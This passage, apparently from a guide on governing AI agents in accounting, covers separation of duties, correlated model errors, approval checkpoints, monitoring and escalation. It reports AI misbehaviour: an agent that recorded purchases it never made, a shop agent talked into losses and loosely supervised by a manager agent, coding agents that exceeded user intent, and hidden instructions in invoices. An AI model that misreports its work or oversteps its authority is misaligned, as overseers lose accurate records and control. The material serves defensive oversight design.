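Most business software groups permissions into roles, an arrangement called role-based access control. An administrator can declare two roles mutually exclusive, so nobody can hold both "invoice entry" and "payment approval". More generally, the software can prevent any user from holding *t* or more roles out of a set of *m*.

Li and colleagues warn against confusing this mechanism with the goal. If someone adds the power to approve payments to the "invoice entry" role, the software will report no violation, even though every invoice clerk can now both enter invoices and approve payments. Li and colleagues also prove that checking whether a set of role rules achieves a given separation policy is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case for large systems. A firm with five duties and a dozen actors, however, can do the check in a spreadsheet.

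Clark and Wilson, as quoted by Li and colleagues, gave another reason for separating duties, and it matters a great deal for agents. Computers usually have no sensors to monitor the real world, so a firm keeps its records true by having different people carry out different parts of an operation. A computer can confirm that an order, a delivery record and an invoice agree, but not that the goods are in the warehouse. If an agent copied the delivery record from the supplier's email, perhaps nobody can tell whether the goods are there.

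All these definitions are based on the number of users. When the users are staff, two users are normally two people, and both would have to be dishonest or mistaken for something to go wrong. But one person may control two agents with separate accounts, or the agents may make the same mistakes. To prevent fraud, a firm therefore has to count the people who control its agents, and to prevent errors, it has to find out how often the agents fail together.

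### How agents defeat the separation

The simplest failure is one agent with conflicting duties. A firm that runs its conflict checks only on staff accounts won't notice it.

Splitting the duties between two agents may not prevent fraud or error. If the agents share a credential, the accounting system treats them as a single user with both sets of permissions. If they share an owner who can change their instructions, that person can commit fraud alone by having one agent enter a false invoice and the other approve it, though the log will show two accounts. If they share a model, they may also make the same mistake. For example, both may mistake a supplier's credit note for an invoice and treat $2,000 that the supplier owes the firm as $2,000 that the firm owes the supplier.

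An agent that serves many users can accumulate all their permissions. Suppose purchasing clerks ask an assistant to add suppliers, and supervisors ask the same assistant to approve payments. Its account needs both permissions, though no employee has both. If the assistant can use only the permissions it shares with the person asking, a clerk cannot use it to approve a payment.

Having a clerk prepare a transaction and a supervisor approve it doesn't fully separate the duties if both use the same agent. The agent may gather the facts for both of them and repeat its own mistake, while the transaction history shows only that two people were involved. If the history also records the agent, the system can block or flag transactions in which one agent worked on both the preparation and the approval.

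Agents that route work can break the separation of duties even if they hold no conflicting permissions. In an example from Emett and colleagues, an internal audit team used AI to send workpapers to reviewers with the right expertise. A control-testing project went to a junior employee because it was tagged incorrectly. The team added a second check before the system could route high-risk papers or those related to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

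In purchasing, a similar error could send a request for approval to the person who made it. If the firm tells the agent to get approvals quickly, the agent may also learn from past response times to prefer the manager who approves everything within a minute. This problem is harder to notice because the process looks efficient to the firm, with faster approvals and an approver's name on every transaction.

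The firm can prevent this by using fixed rules to list eligible approvers, excluding the requester and anyone without enough authority, and letting the agent choose only from that list. Emett and colleagues also recommend simulating routing changes before they go live and showing people why an item came to them.

The last failure occurs when a reviewer can change the agent's settings. Many agents attach a confidence score to each result, and whoever sets the threshold for automatic posting decides which results a person will see. Suppose an agent matches 1,000 transactions a day. At a threshold of 95, it posts 700 automatically and sends 300 to a reviewer. The reviewer falls behind and lowers the threshold to 85, so the agent posts 900 and sends her 100. She reviews those carefully and reports that the backlog is gone. Her manager sees an improvement in productivity, although 200 entries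 a day are no longer being reviewed.

Emett and colleagues call the gradual version of this "threshold creep". Their main remedy is to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output, and to record the division in a matrix of duties. They apply it to an agent that reconciles accounts:

- The agent posts automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy.
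- Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it.
- Any change to the threshold needs several approvers and logged evidence.
- After a change, staff check a sample of the agent's postings for accuracy and keep monitoring its behavior.

Requiring several approvers works only if they have different interests. Three managers who all have targets for clearing the backlog will probably agree to a lower threshold. At least one approver should be someone who has to explain the errors, such as the controller, who is the executive in charge of the accounts.

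According to the guidance, the older rules on separating duties in accounting systems are still necessary, though it does not repeat them. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises firms to match the amount of review, approval and separation to the risk of each use. A low-risk setting, such as the threshold for sorting incoming mail into folders, doesn't need three signatures.

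### A purchase-to-payment process with three agents

A conflict matrix lists a firm's duties along both sides and marks the pairs that one actor shouldn't hold. This one is for an invented wholesaler:

| | Ordering | Recording deliveries | Entering invoices | Approving payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier records** | Conflict | Acceptable | Conflict | Conflict |
| **Ordering** | | Conflict | Acceptable | Conflict |
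| **Recording deliveries** | | | Conflict | Conflict |
| **Entering invoices** | | | | Conflict |

Eight of the ten pairs conflict. Someone who maintains supplier records and enters invoices, for example, could invent a supplier and bill the wholesaler. Someone who orders goods and records deliveries could record the delivery of goods that never came. Ordering and entering invoices can go together, as in Clark and Wilson's example. So can maintaining supplier records and recording deliveries, because neither duty creates a debt or pays one.

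Ordering, deliveries and payments all conflict with one another, so the wholesaler needs at least three separate actors. Three are enough if one handles supplier records and deliveries, another handles orders and invoices, and a third handles payments.

The wholesaler has three agents, but it has divided the work differently:

| Agent | Duties | Login | Who configures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Supplier records, ordering | BUY-01 | Automation manager |
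| Invoice agent | Recording deliveries, entering invoices | FIN-01 | Automation manager |
| Payment agent | Approving payments | FIN-01 | Automation manager |

The number of violations depends on what the wholesaler treats as a single actor:

| Single actor | Pairs in conflict | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Supplier records with ordering, and deliveries with invoices | 2 |
| Each login | The same two, plus payments with deliveries and payments with invoices | 4 |
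| Each person who configures agents | Every conflicting pair | 8 |

If the wholesaler counts only agents, it passes a simple three-party test, because all three agents are needed to complete the five duties. But two conflicts remain, so a firm has to check the pairs as well as the total.

One of those conflicts soon costs the wholesaler money. It orders 40 pallets at $300 each. The supplier sends 25 but confirms 40 by email and bills for 40. The invoice agent records 40 pallets as delivered, based on the email, and then enters the invoice. The payment agent compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, finds 40 in all three, and approves the payment. The wholesaler has paid $4,500 for 15 pallets that never arrived.

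The repair takes two duties away from the agents and divides control over the other three:

| Duty | Who performs it | Who controls how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | A purchasing clerk, who calls the supplier before changing bank details | Head of purchasing |
| Ordering | Purchasing agent, on BUY-01 | Automation manager |
| Recording deliveries | Warehouse staff, who count the goods | Warehouse manager |
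| Entering invoices | Invoice agent, on FIN-01 | Automation manager |
| Approving payments | Payment agent, on a new login, PAY-01 | Treasury systems analyst |

The automation manager can keep the ordering and invoice-entry agents because those duties don't conflict, but someone else has to configure the payment agent. An administrator of the agent platform might still be able to change all three, so the wholesaler also sets the platform to require a second approver, from outside IT, for any change to the payment agent. A finance employee with none of the five duties compares the payments with the bank statement each month.

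No pair of duties in the matrix now violates the separation rules, but a warehouse worker could still conspire with a supplier and confirm 40 pallets when 25 arrive. Separating duties does much less to prevent fraud by two people working together than by one person alone, so the warehouse manager needs to recount some deliveries without warning.

The wholesaler has another problem that the matrix can't show. The invoice agent and the payment agent run on the same model.

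### Whether a second agent counts as an independent checker

Suppose the invoice agent enters 10,000 invoices and gets 200 wrong. If the payment agent misses 10 percent of those errors, the wholesaler pays 20 bad invoices. If it shares the invoice agent's blind spots and misses 60 percent, the wholesaler pays 120:

$$200 \times 0.10 = 20 \qquad\qquad 200 \times 0.60 = 120$$

These figures are invented, but they use the right rate to ask about, which is the share of the *invoice agent's own* errors that the checker misses. A vendor might truthfully claim that its checker catches 90 percent of errors that testers planted at random, but many of those would be errors the invoice agent never makes. The errors it does make are likely to be hard for a similar model to catch.

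*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the second, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

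Buying the second model from another company helps less than a firm might hope. Two models shared more errors when they came from the same company, but also when both were accurate, even if their companies and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

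Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. Weaker models then looked more accurate than they were, because the grading model accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. A payment agent could approve a bad invoice for the same reason.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A comparison with random choice ignores that. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme case in which 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 picked the same wrong answer out of nine.

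Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong answers by comparing each pair of models' errors with the other models' errors on the same question. They ran 38 models five times each on ten sets of questions. To predict which pairs would fail together, they compressed pairs of the models' responses to separate, open-ended prompts, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together.

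Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the pairs of models with the least similar patterns as in the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum). Using different models therefore gives some protection, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The relationship held on all ten sets of questions but was modest (partial rank correlation of −0.22), so a firm couldn't choose a checker by difference in patterns alone. Tieman and Markou warn that a second reviewer with the same weaknesses adds only "nominal redundancy", so a payment with two approvals in the log would be no better protected than a payment with one.

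*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review on material closer to office work than multiple-choice questions are. One model wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in all. The same model or one of three models from other developers then reviewed them across 900 sessions. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model together found 56.7 percent.

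The gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheap outside model did no better than the original model. When the original model reviewed its own material, it made no significant difference whether it did so in a fresh session or in the one where it wrote the material. So a firm gains little by having the same model review its work in a new session.

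Song is the paper's only author, and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output needed to verify them. The planted errors also weren't the writing model's own mistakes, so the experiment may understate how much a model overlooks in its own work. Newer models would probably find more errors, but the better pair in this experiment still missed 43 percent.

Earlier studies raised a different worry, that a model acting as judge favors its own output. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that most of this effect has a simpler explanation. A model tends to judge badly on questions that it also answers badly, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it is unsure, whoever wrote it. They reran four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets. In each case where the judge's own answer was the worse one, they measured how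 likely the judge was to choose it, and then substituted an equally poor answer from another model:

$$\text{self-preference} = \Pr(\text{picks own poor answer}) - \Pr(\text{picks another model's poor answer})$$

On a test of helpfulness, for example, one small model chose its own inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6 percent, of which 4.9 points remained after the subtraction. Across the experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance, but others still showed a smaller real bias.

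This is only partly reassuring, because a firm loses the same money whether the checker favors its own work or just can't recognize the error. But the cause affects the remedy. Hiding which agent prepared an invoice would address only favoritism, which is the smaller part of the problem. The firm needs a checker that is better at the cases the first agent gets wrong.

The wholesaler could test for that by collecting 100 invoices that the invoice agent got wrong, mixing them with correct ones, and counting how many of the 100 the payment agent passes. It should repeat the test when either model changes.

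The wholesaler can also make the two agents less alike. The payment agent should read the original invoice and order, because if it relies on the invoice agent's summary and the summary leaves out the words "credit note", it can't catch the mistake. Fixed rules should handle every check they can. A rule that removes letters and leading zeros from invoice numbers, then compares the supplier and the amount, would flag "INV-0417" and "417" as a match every time. Emett and colleagues accept comparison with fixed algorithms as well as with independent models.

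A second agent that passes such a test is useful against errors, but it counts as a separate party for preventing fraud only if different people control the two agents.

### The argument that agents have no motive to steal

A firm might reasonably ask why an agent's duties need to be separated if separation exists to stop theft. In 39 percent of ACFE's cases, the perpetrator was living beyond their means, but an agent has no living expenses and no personal use for stolen money. Combining duties also reduces handovers, where information can be lost.

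Separating duties guards against theft by the person doing the work, but it also helps when an honest person makes a mistake or is deceived. Li and colleagues quote a 1973 observation by the computer scientist Roger Needham that when a lock needs two keys, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it.

Agents, like people, make accidental errors. In another example from Emett and colleagues, a finance center used AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. A wrong currency setting made the system reject several matches, which delayed the month-end accounts by two days. That mistake was easy to notice because it stopped the work. If a wrong setting made the system accept bad matches, the work would continue, and if the same agent also gave the final approval, the firm might not find out for months.

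If one agent controls both supplier records and payments, an outside fraudster who wants to redirect a payment has to fool only that agent. Splitting the duties between two agents means the fraudster has to fool both. This offers less protection when both agents read the same invoice PDF, since one hidden instruction might work on each of them. The agent that approves payments should therefore take bank details from the supplier record and never from the invoice.

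Whoever configures the agent can commit the breach of trust. Emett and colleagues tell firms to consider malicious configuration changes when they assess fraud risk. IT staff already committed the fraud in 74 of ACFE's cases, with a median loss of $150,000, compared with 261 cases and $164,000 for accounting staff. Those cases aren't evidence about agents in particular, but agents give IT staff more opportunity. A dishonest programmer would have needed the cooperation or passwords of the five clerks who did the wholesaler's five duties, but a manager in charge of all three agents needs neither.

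One agent can handle some combinations of duties. For example, it can enter invoices and answer suppliers' questions about when they'll be paid, because a mistake in either task can't by itself cause a payment. Duties that together can create a debt and pay it must be separated at least as strictly for an agent as for a person, and the firm also has to apply that separation to the people who configure the agent.

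### Compensating controls for small firms

A firm with four employees can't give every duty to a different person. It can use compensating controls, which make a fraud or error easier to detect when the firm can't fully separate the duties. In ACFE's cases, organizations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss, $126,000, and far fewer controls than larger ones. The loss columns in this table cover organizations of every size:

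| Control | Under 100 employees | 100 or more employees | Median loss with it | Median loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 41% | 79% | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Proactive data monitoring | 17% | 58% | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% | $74,000 | $149,000 |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8% | 32% | $65,000 | $128,000 |

Firms that use these controls may be better run in other ways, so adopting one won't necessarily halve a firm's losses. But a small firm can do a modest version of each in a few hours a month.

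A hypothetical garden-supply shop has an owner, a bookkeeper, two sales assistants who have nothing to do with purchasing, and one agent that the bookkeeper configures. The wholesaler's matrix calls for three separate actors, but the shop has only two, because the agent counts with the bookkeeper. However the shop divides the five duties between them, at least two conflicts will remain. It is best to leave these conflicts with the owner because, if she owns the whole business, she would be stealing from herself. She takes supplier records, deliveries and payments, while the bookkeeper and the agent take orders and invoices.

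That arrangement deals with theft but leaves the owner's own mistakes unchecked, and a busy owner may approve whatever the agent has prepared. So the shop adds some cheap checks:

- The bank sends its statements directly to the owner and alerts her to every new payee.
- The accounting software emails her a weekly list of possible duplicates, which a fixed rule produces.
- Once a month, on a day she doesn't announce, she traces ten payments back to the goods.
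- The shop's outside accountant receives a notice of every change to the agent's instructions or thresholds, and reviews the owner's changes to supplier records each quarter.

Mandatory vacation needs some adjustment when an agent does part of the work. It works on staff because a person who is hiding something usually has to be there to keep hiding it, and a replacement may notice discrepancies. But if the bookkeeper goes away for two weeks and the agent keeps running on her instructions, the replacement may see nothing unusual. The accountant should pause the agent for a few of those days, enter the invoices by hand, and compare the results with what the agent would have done.

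## Reporting lines, human approvals and escalation

After a firm separates its agents' duties, people still have to watch the work, approve the risky parts and stop an agent when something goes wrong. At the manufacturer, the invoice agent reports to three groups of people, and each group checks for something different.

### Who the agent reports to

Ruth Hagen, the head of accounts payable, is in the first line and receives the agent's daily results, including how many invoices it entered, how many it couldn't match and which suppliers complained. "Reporting" here just means that the figures go to a person who has to act on them.

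Hagen signs for the agent's limit of $10,000 per invoice. The risk team, the second line, checks that the limit fits the losses the firm is willing to accept, tracks how often the agent reaches it, and challenges her if she wants to raise it. Internal audit, the third line, tests the work of both Hagen and the risk team. It might trace 50 paid invoices back to the goods without relying on anyone's reports, and then tell the board what it found.

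An IBM white paper on financial services argues that agents need more explicit and continuous use of the existing three lines, not a new system of governance. That seems right for an invoice agent, whose mistakes mostly resemble a clerk's. Small firms may struggle to staff all three lines, and the head of internal audit may be the only person who knows how to monitor an agent. The IIA requires safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line work like this. One sensible safeguard is to have an outside auditor test the monitoring.

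The invoice agent is a poor source for the risk team's figures, even though it has already read every invoice. It paid both "INV-0417" and "417" because it treated them as different debts, so it will probably count them separately in its monthly report too. The risk team would see "duplicates: 0" and have no reason to ask questions. A planted instruction that changes what the agent pays could also change what it reports.

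An agent's record of its own work can be false. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run small businesses, had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a Fortune conference in June 2026. About 25 journalists sent it requests, often at the same time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the agent lost track of several orders and recorded buying items that it hadn't bought. A monitor that relied on those notes would have reported the orders as complete.

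The invoice agent can still check its own work as a first-line control, which will catch some errors. The second line needs figures from sources the agent can't change, such as bank statements and suppliers' statements of what they are owed. A separate monitoring agent could compare them, and IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents as an option. The risk team should configure the monitoring agent and test it on the invoice agent's past mistakes.

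### Where a person has to approve

An approval checkpoint is a point where an agent must stop until a person agrees. IMDA describes four kinds. The manufacturer's examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | At the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data, or final decisions in healthcare or law | Accepting a supplier's new contract terms |
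| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently, sending messages, making payments | Releasing a payment |
| Atypical | Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Entering an invoice for three times the supplier's usual amount |
| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user chooses | Moving a payment by more than a week, if the treasury analyst has asked to see such changes |

The firm can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. To identify atypical actions, it needs a measure of what is normal. Delivery routes are a good example because software can calculate the median. Users should be able to add checkpoints to the firm's own, but not remove any.

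A simple yes or no from the approver is enough when an agent requests access to a database. For a complicated task, IMDA suggests letting the approver edit the agent's plan before the agent starts, and for high-risk actions the firm can require a written reason. Requiring a reason is useful partly because it slows the approver down, although a busy approver may paste in the same sentence every time.

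IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear, with a confidence score where that helps. The manufacturer's supervisor currently sees a list of 300 lines and a total. It would be better to ask the supervisor whether to pay $4,800 for invoice 417, with a warning that the same supplier billed the same amount six days earlier under the number INV-0417. The request should also state that the firm can't recall the money after 4 p.m. A fixed rule has to flag the match between the invoices, because the agent didn't notice it.

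Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, divide an approval rule into four fields: who decides, what the agent needs from them, when it must ask and how the request reaches them. In their example, which is illustrative and untested, an email agent asks the person who started the task to approve each draft. If a firm used this rule for payments, people could approve their own requests. A language model also decides whether the "when" condition is met, so it could skip a checkpoint by mistake. The payment system should therefore enforce the checkpoint, as it does the agent's other limits.

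### Tencent's CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy is a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and that its engineers use. It can plan, write, test and deploy software. IMDA describes its default approvals, which depend on what the agent wants to do:

- **Reading files:** it needs no approval.
- **Editing files:** an engineer must approve, and the approval lasts for that session only.
- **Running shell commands:** an engineer must approve. These are typed instructions to the operating system, and they can do almost anything on the computer. The approval is permanent for that project or command.
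- **Fetching something from the network:** an engineer must approve.
- **Using outside tools:** rules allow the tool, forbid it or make the agent ask, with an extra check the first time someone connects a new source of tools.

A user or organization can change the defaults for each project. Looser settings may be reasonable for routine edits to a prototype with no access to live systems, but a project that can reach passwords or customer data needs stricter ones.

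CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the agent proposes a line of code that few managers could read, and explains that it will save a compressed, dated backup of a database. It says the database won't change because this is a "read-only operation". That is true of the database, but the command also creates a new file containing a full copy of the data, and the explanation doesn't say who can open it. An accurate explanation can therefore leave out the main risk for an approver worried about leaks.

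The permanent approval of shell commands is the weakest of the defaults, since one hasty click can apply for years. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, if an engineer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, CodeBuddy can ask again when the agent proposes a similar command that also writes an unexpected file. IMDA gives no figures on how many bad commands Tencent's engineers catch, but a competitor has published such figures for its own product.

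### How often people catch a bad request

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rate was 97 percent by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them.

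The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. An automated check, which uses a language model to classify each action as safe or unsafe, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

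The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed level. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked only six that it had allowed.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. An engineer who could delete her own company's customer database would probably read more carefully. But the gap is so large that closing it would take a great deal of extra care.

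Other figures from the company suggest that people put more effort into larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, and the figure doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans more often. But a firm could reasonably ask its staff to approve one plan for a task instead of 40 steps.

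Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In an earlier Anthropic study, summarized by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. Interrupting works for a programmer who is watching the screen and can undo an edit, but it helps less when an agent sends money and its supervisor isn't watching or can't reverse the payment.

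People who deliberately look for errors do better, but the managers in Wiles and colleagues' label experiment still caught only about 41 percent of the planted errors.

In a separate test, Anthropic ran the automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17 percent, or about nine. In these cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

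### Override rates, response times and planted errors

IMDA suggests using the override rate and response times to measure whether approvers are still paying attention. The override rate is the share of the agent's actions that people reject or change, and a low rate may mean they approve everything. Very short response times may mean the same. For example, if the manufacturer's supervisor approves 300 lines in ten minutes, she spends an average of two seconds on each.

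But a low override rate may also mean that the agent is good. If it makes six mistakes in 1,000 invoices and the supervisor catches them all, her override rate is 0.6 percent. If it makes 60 and she catches six, her override rate is also 0.6 percent. To tell these cases apart, the firm can plant errors in her queue and count how many she finds. Ignoring correct invoices that she rejects by mistake, the calculation is:

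$$\text{agent's mistakes} \approx \frac{\text{mistakes she caught}}{\text{share of planted errors she caught}}$$

Suppose the firm plants 40 errors. If the supervisor catches 36 (90 percent), the agent probably made about seven mistakes of its own, and one got through. If she catches four (10 percent), the agent probably made about 60, and 54 got through. The second estimate is rough, because with only 40 planted errors her true catch rate could be from about 4 to 23 percent, but she is clearly missing most of the errors.

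The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well the supervisor catches errors. They should also be rare, because a supervisor who knows that every fifth invoice contains a planted error will read more carefully than usual. The firm can tell staff that it plants errors without telling them when. It also needs a rule in the payment system that blocks every planted invoice, including those the supervisor approves.

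Response times are more informative when the firm compares them across different items. Two seconds may be enough for a $40 bill from a regular supplier. If the supervisor also takes two seconds over a $9,800 bill from a new supplier, she probably isn't reading either bill.

IMDA also recommends looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Such an approver may be the only careful one, so if four supervisors reject 1 percent of items and a fifth rejects 6 percent, the firm should check the fifth's rejections before deciding who needs training. The firm also shouldn't set targets for the override rate, because people would meet them by rejecting harmless invoices.

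### More exceptions than anyone can review

Retraining won't help approvers who simply have too much to read. Suppose an agent at a larger firm handles 1,200 items a day and sends 15 percent of them to a person as exceptions, each of which takes four minutes to review properly. These figures are invented:

$$1{,}200 \times 0.15 \times 4 = 720 \text{ minutes} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

The agent's owner has 30 minutes a day to review exceptions, which is enough to review about seven of the day's 180 properly. The other 173 then join the backlog. To clear the whole queue, she would have to spend only ten seconds on each exception, and the log would still show 180 human approvals. Her manager will probably prefer that she clear the queue, because the process would then look under control.

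The firm could have two people each spend six hours a day on the work. It could also look for common causes. If 90 of the exceptions arose because one supplier changed its invoice format, fixing the matching rule halves the queue. Or the firm could give the agent fewer items until there are enough reviewers. It shouldn't shorten the queue by lowering the agent's confidence threshold.

The firm should calculate the time needed to review exceptions before the agent starts. If each exception takes four minutes, an owner with half an hour a day can handle an exception rate of only about 0.6 percent. If tests show a rate of 15 percent, the business case for the agent should include the cost of 12 hours of review a day.

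### Review before action, by exception and by sample

A firm can have a person review each action before it happens, review only those that a rule or the agent flags, or check a random sample afterward. Most processes need a mix of these methods.

| | Before action | By exception | By sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does best | Stops a particular mistake | Directs limited time to known risks | Finds mistakes that nobody expected |
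| Main weakness | Attention falls as requests pile up | Misses whatever nobody flags | Comes too late for the item in question |
| Suits | Large payments and changes to bank details | Invoices that don't match an order | Routine invoices that do match |

Review before action is the only one of the three that can stop an individual wrong payment before the money leaves the account. The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to use it sparingly. An approver has time to call every supplier when there are five changes to bank details a day, but not when there are 300 routine invoices.

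In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the network company Extreme Networks argues that people should evaluate outcomes instead of approving every action. He describes an agent that repairs a network at 2 a.m. and leaves a full account of its changes for someone to check in the morning. He also describes a badly built agent that makes the same repair but adds three broader changes that aren't explained in the logs, so the person reading the logs concludes that all is well. His argument suits repairs that the firm can reverse in the morning, but it is weaker for payments because the money may be gone by then.

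Reviewing by exception depends on whoever or whatever selects the exceptions. The agent saw nothing odd about "INV-0417" and "417", so it wouldn't have flagged either. A random sample can find this kind of mistake because it doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. If 2 percent of routine invoices are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one bad one:

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

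Sampling works poorly for rare mistakes. If one invoice in 2,000 is a duplicate and the firm checks 20 a day, finding the first duplicate will take an average of 100 working days. A fixed rule that compares invoice numbers would find it the day it arrived. For rare mistakes the firm already knows about, a rule is nearly always better than more sampling.

### Agents that manage other agents

When people can't keep up, a firm may consider putting another agent in charge. Anthropic and Andon Labs tried this in Project Vend, where an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, staff talked Claudius into selling goods at a loss. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive.

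Seymour Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report to it in a chat channel and get its approval for financial decisions. After Seymour Cash was introduced, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away fell by half.

The manager agent was less strict than those figures suggest. It denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures.

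Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a quote, helped more than the chief executive did. A second new agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, also did better than the chief executive, and Anthropic credits the clear division of work. Anthropic changed many things over the same months, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed.

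Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code also uses one model to supervise another, and it did much better than Seymour Cash, perhaps partly because of its design. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway its decision. It has one narrow question to answer and no sales target, whereas Seymour Cash had revenue goals and long conversations with the agent it supervised. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison only suggests that a narrow checker works better than a general manager.

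The check also examines a task when one agent hands it to another. The second agent receives the instruction as if a user had sent it, so the work looks authorized even if no person asked for it. For the same reason, a firm's records should never count a manager agent's approval as a person's.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customers. Lichtenberg reports that the company says these businesses have no human decision-makers, but people have since made some important decisions at its San Francisco shop, Andon Market. Luna, the agent in charge, had written an attendance policy but stopped applying it, and one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up the policy and reconsider. Luna then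 recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company is the worker's legal employer, so it answers for the decision.

Human staff at the company's café in Stockholm caught some of the manager agent's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas told the agent they couldn't cook the eggs, and later displayed its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. They noticed the eggs only because they had to work with them. An office agent that reports to another agent may have no human colleague who has to work with what it produces.

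### Escalation and the authority to stop

When an agent needs approval and nobody answers, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. Anthropic built a version of this into Claude Code. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends.

The alternative is to approve unanswered requests automatically after a set time. Requests would then go through when the supervisor was out sick, and a fraudster who knew this could send invoices just before a public holiday. Refusing a payment usually leads to a late fee and an annoyed supplier, which is a smaller loss than a payment to the wrong account.

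Refusing by default can still bring work to a halt if nobody has a deputy. Two visitors to Andon Market tried to buy mugs while the agent was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't accept any form of payment because no one had authorized it, The Next Web reports, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. The manufacturer can avoid this with an escalation path that uses its existing limits on authority. The times here are invented:

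| Waiting time | Who receives the request | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Batch supervisor | Approve up to $10,000, reject, or hold |
| 30 minutes | Head of accounts payable | Approve up to $50,000, or pause the agent |
| 2 hours | Finance director | Approve any amount, or pause the agent |
| Bank's cut-off at 4 p.m. | Nobody | The payment waits until the next working day |

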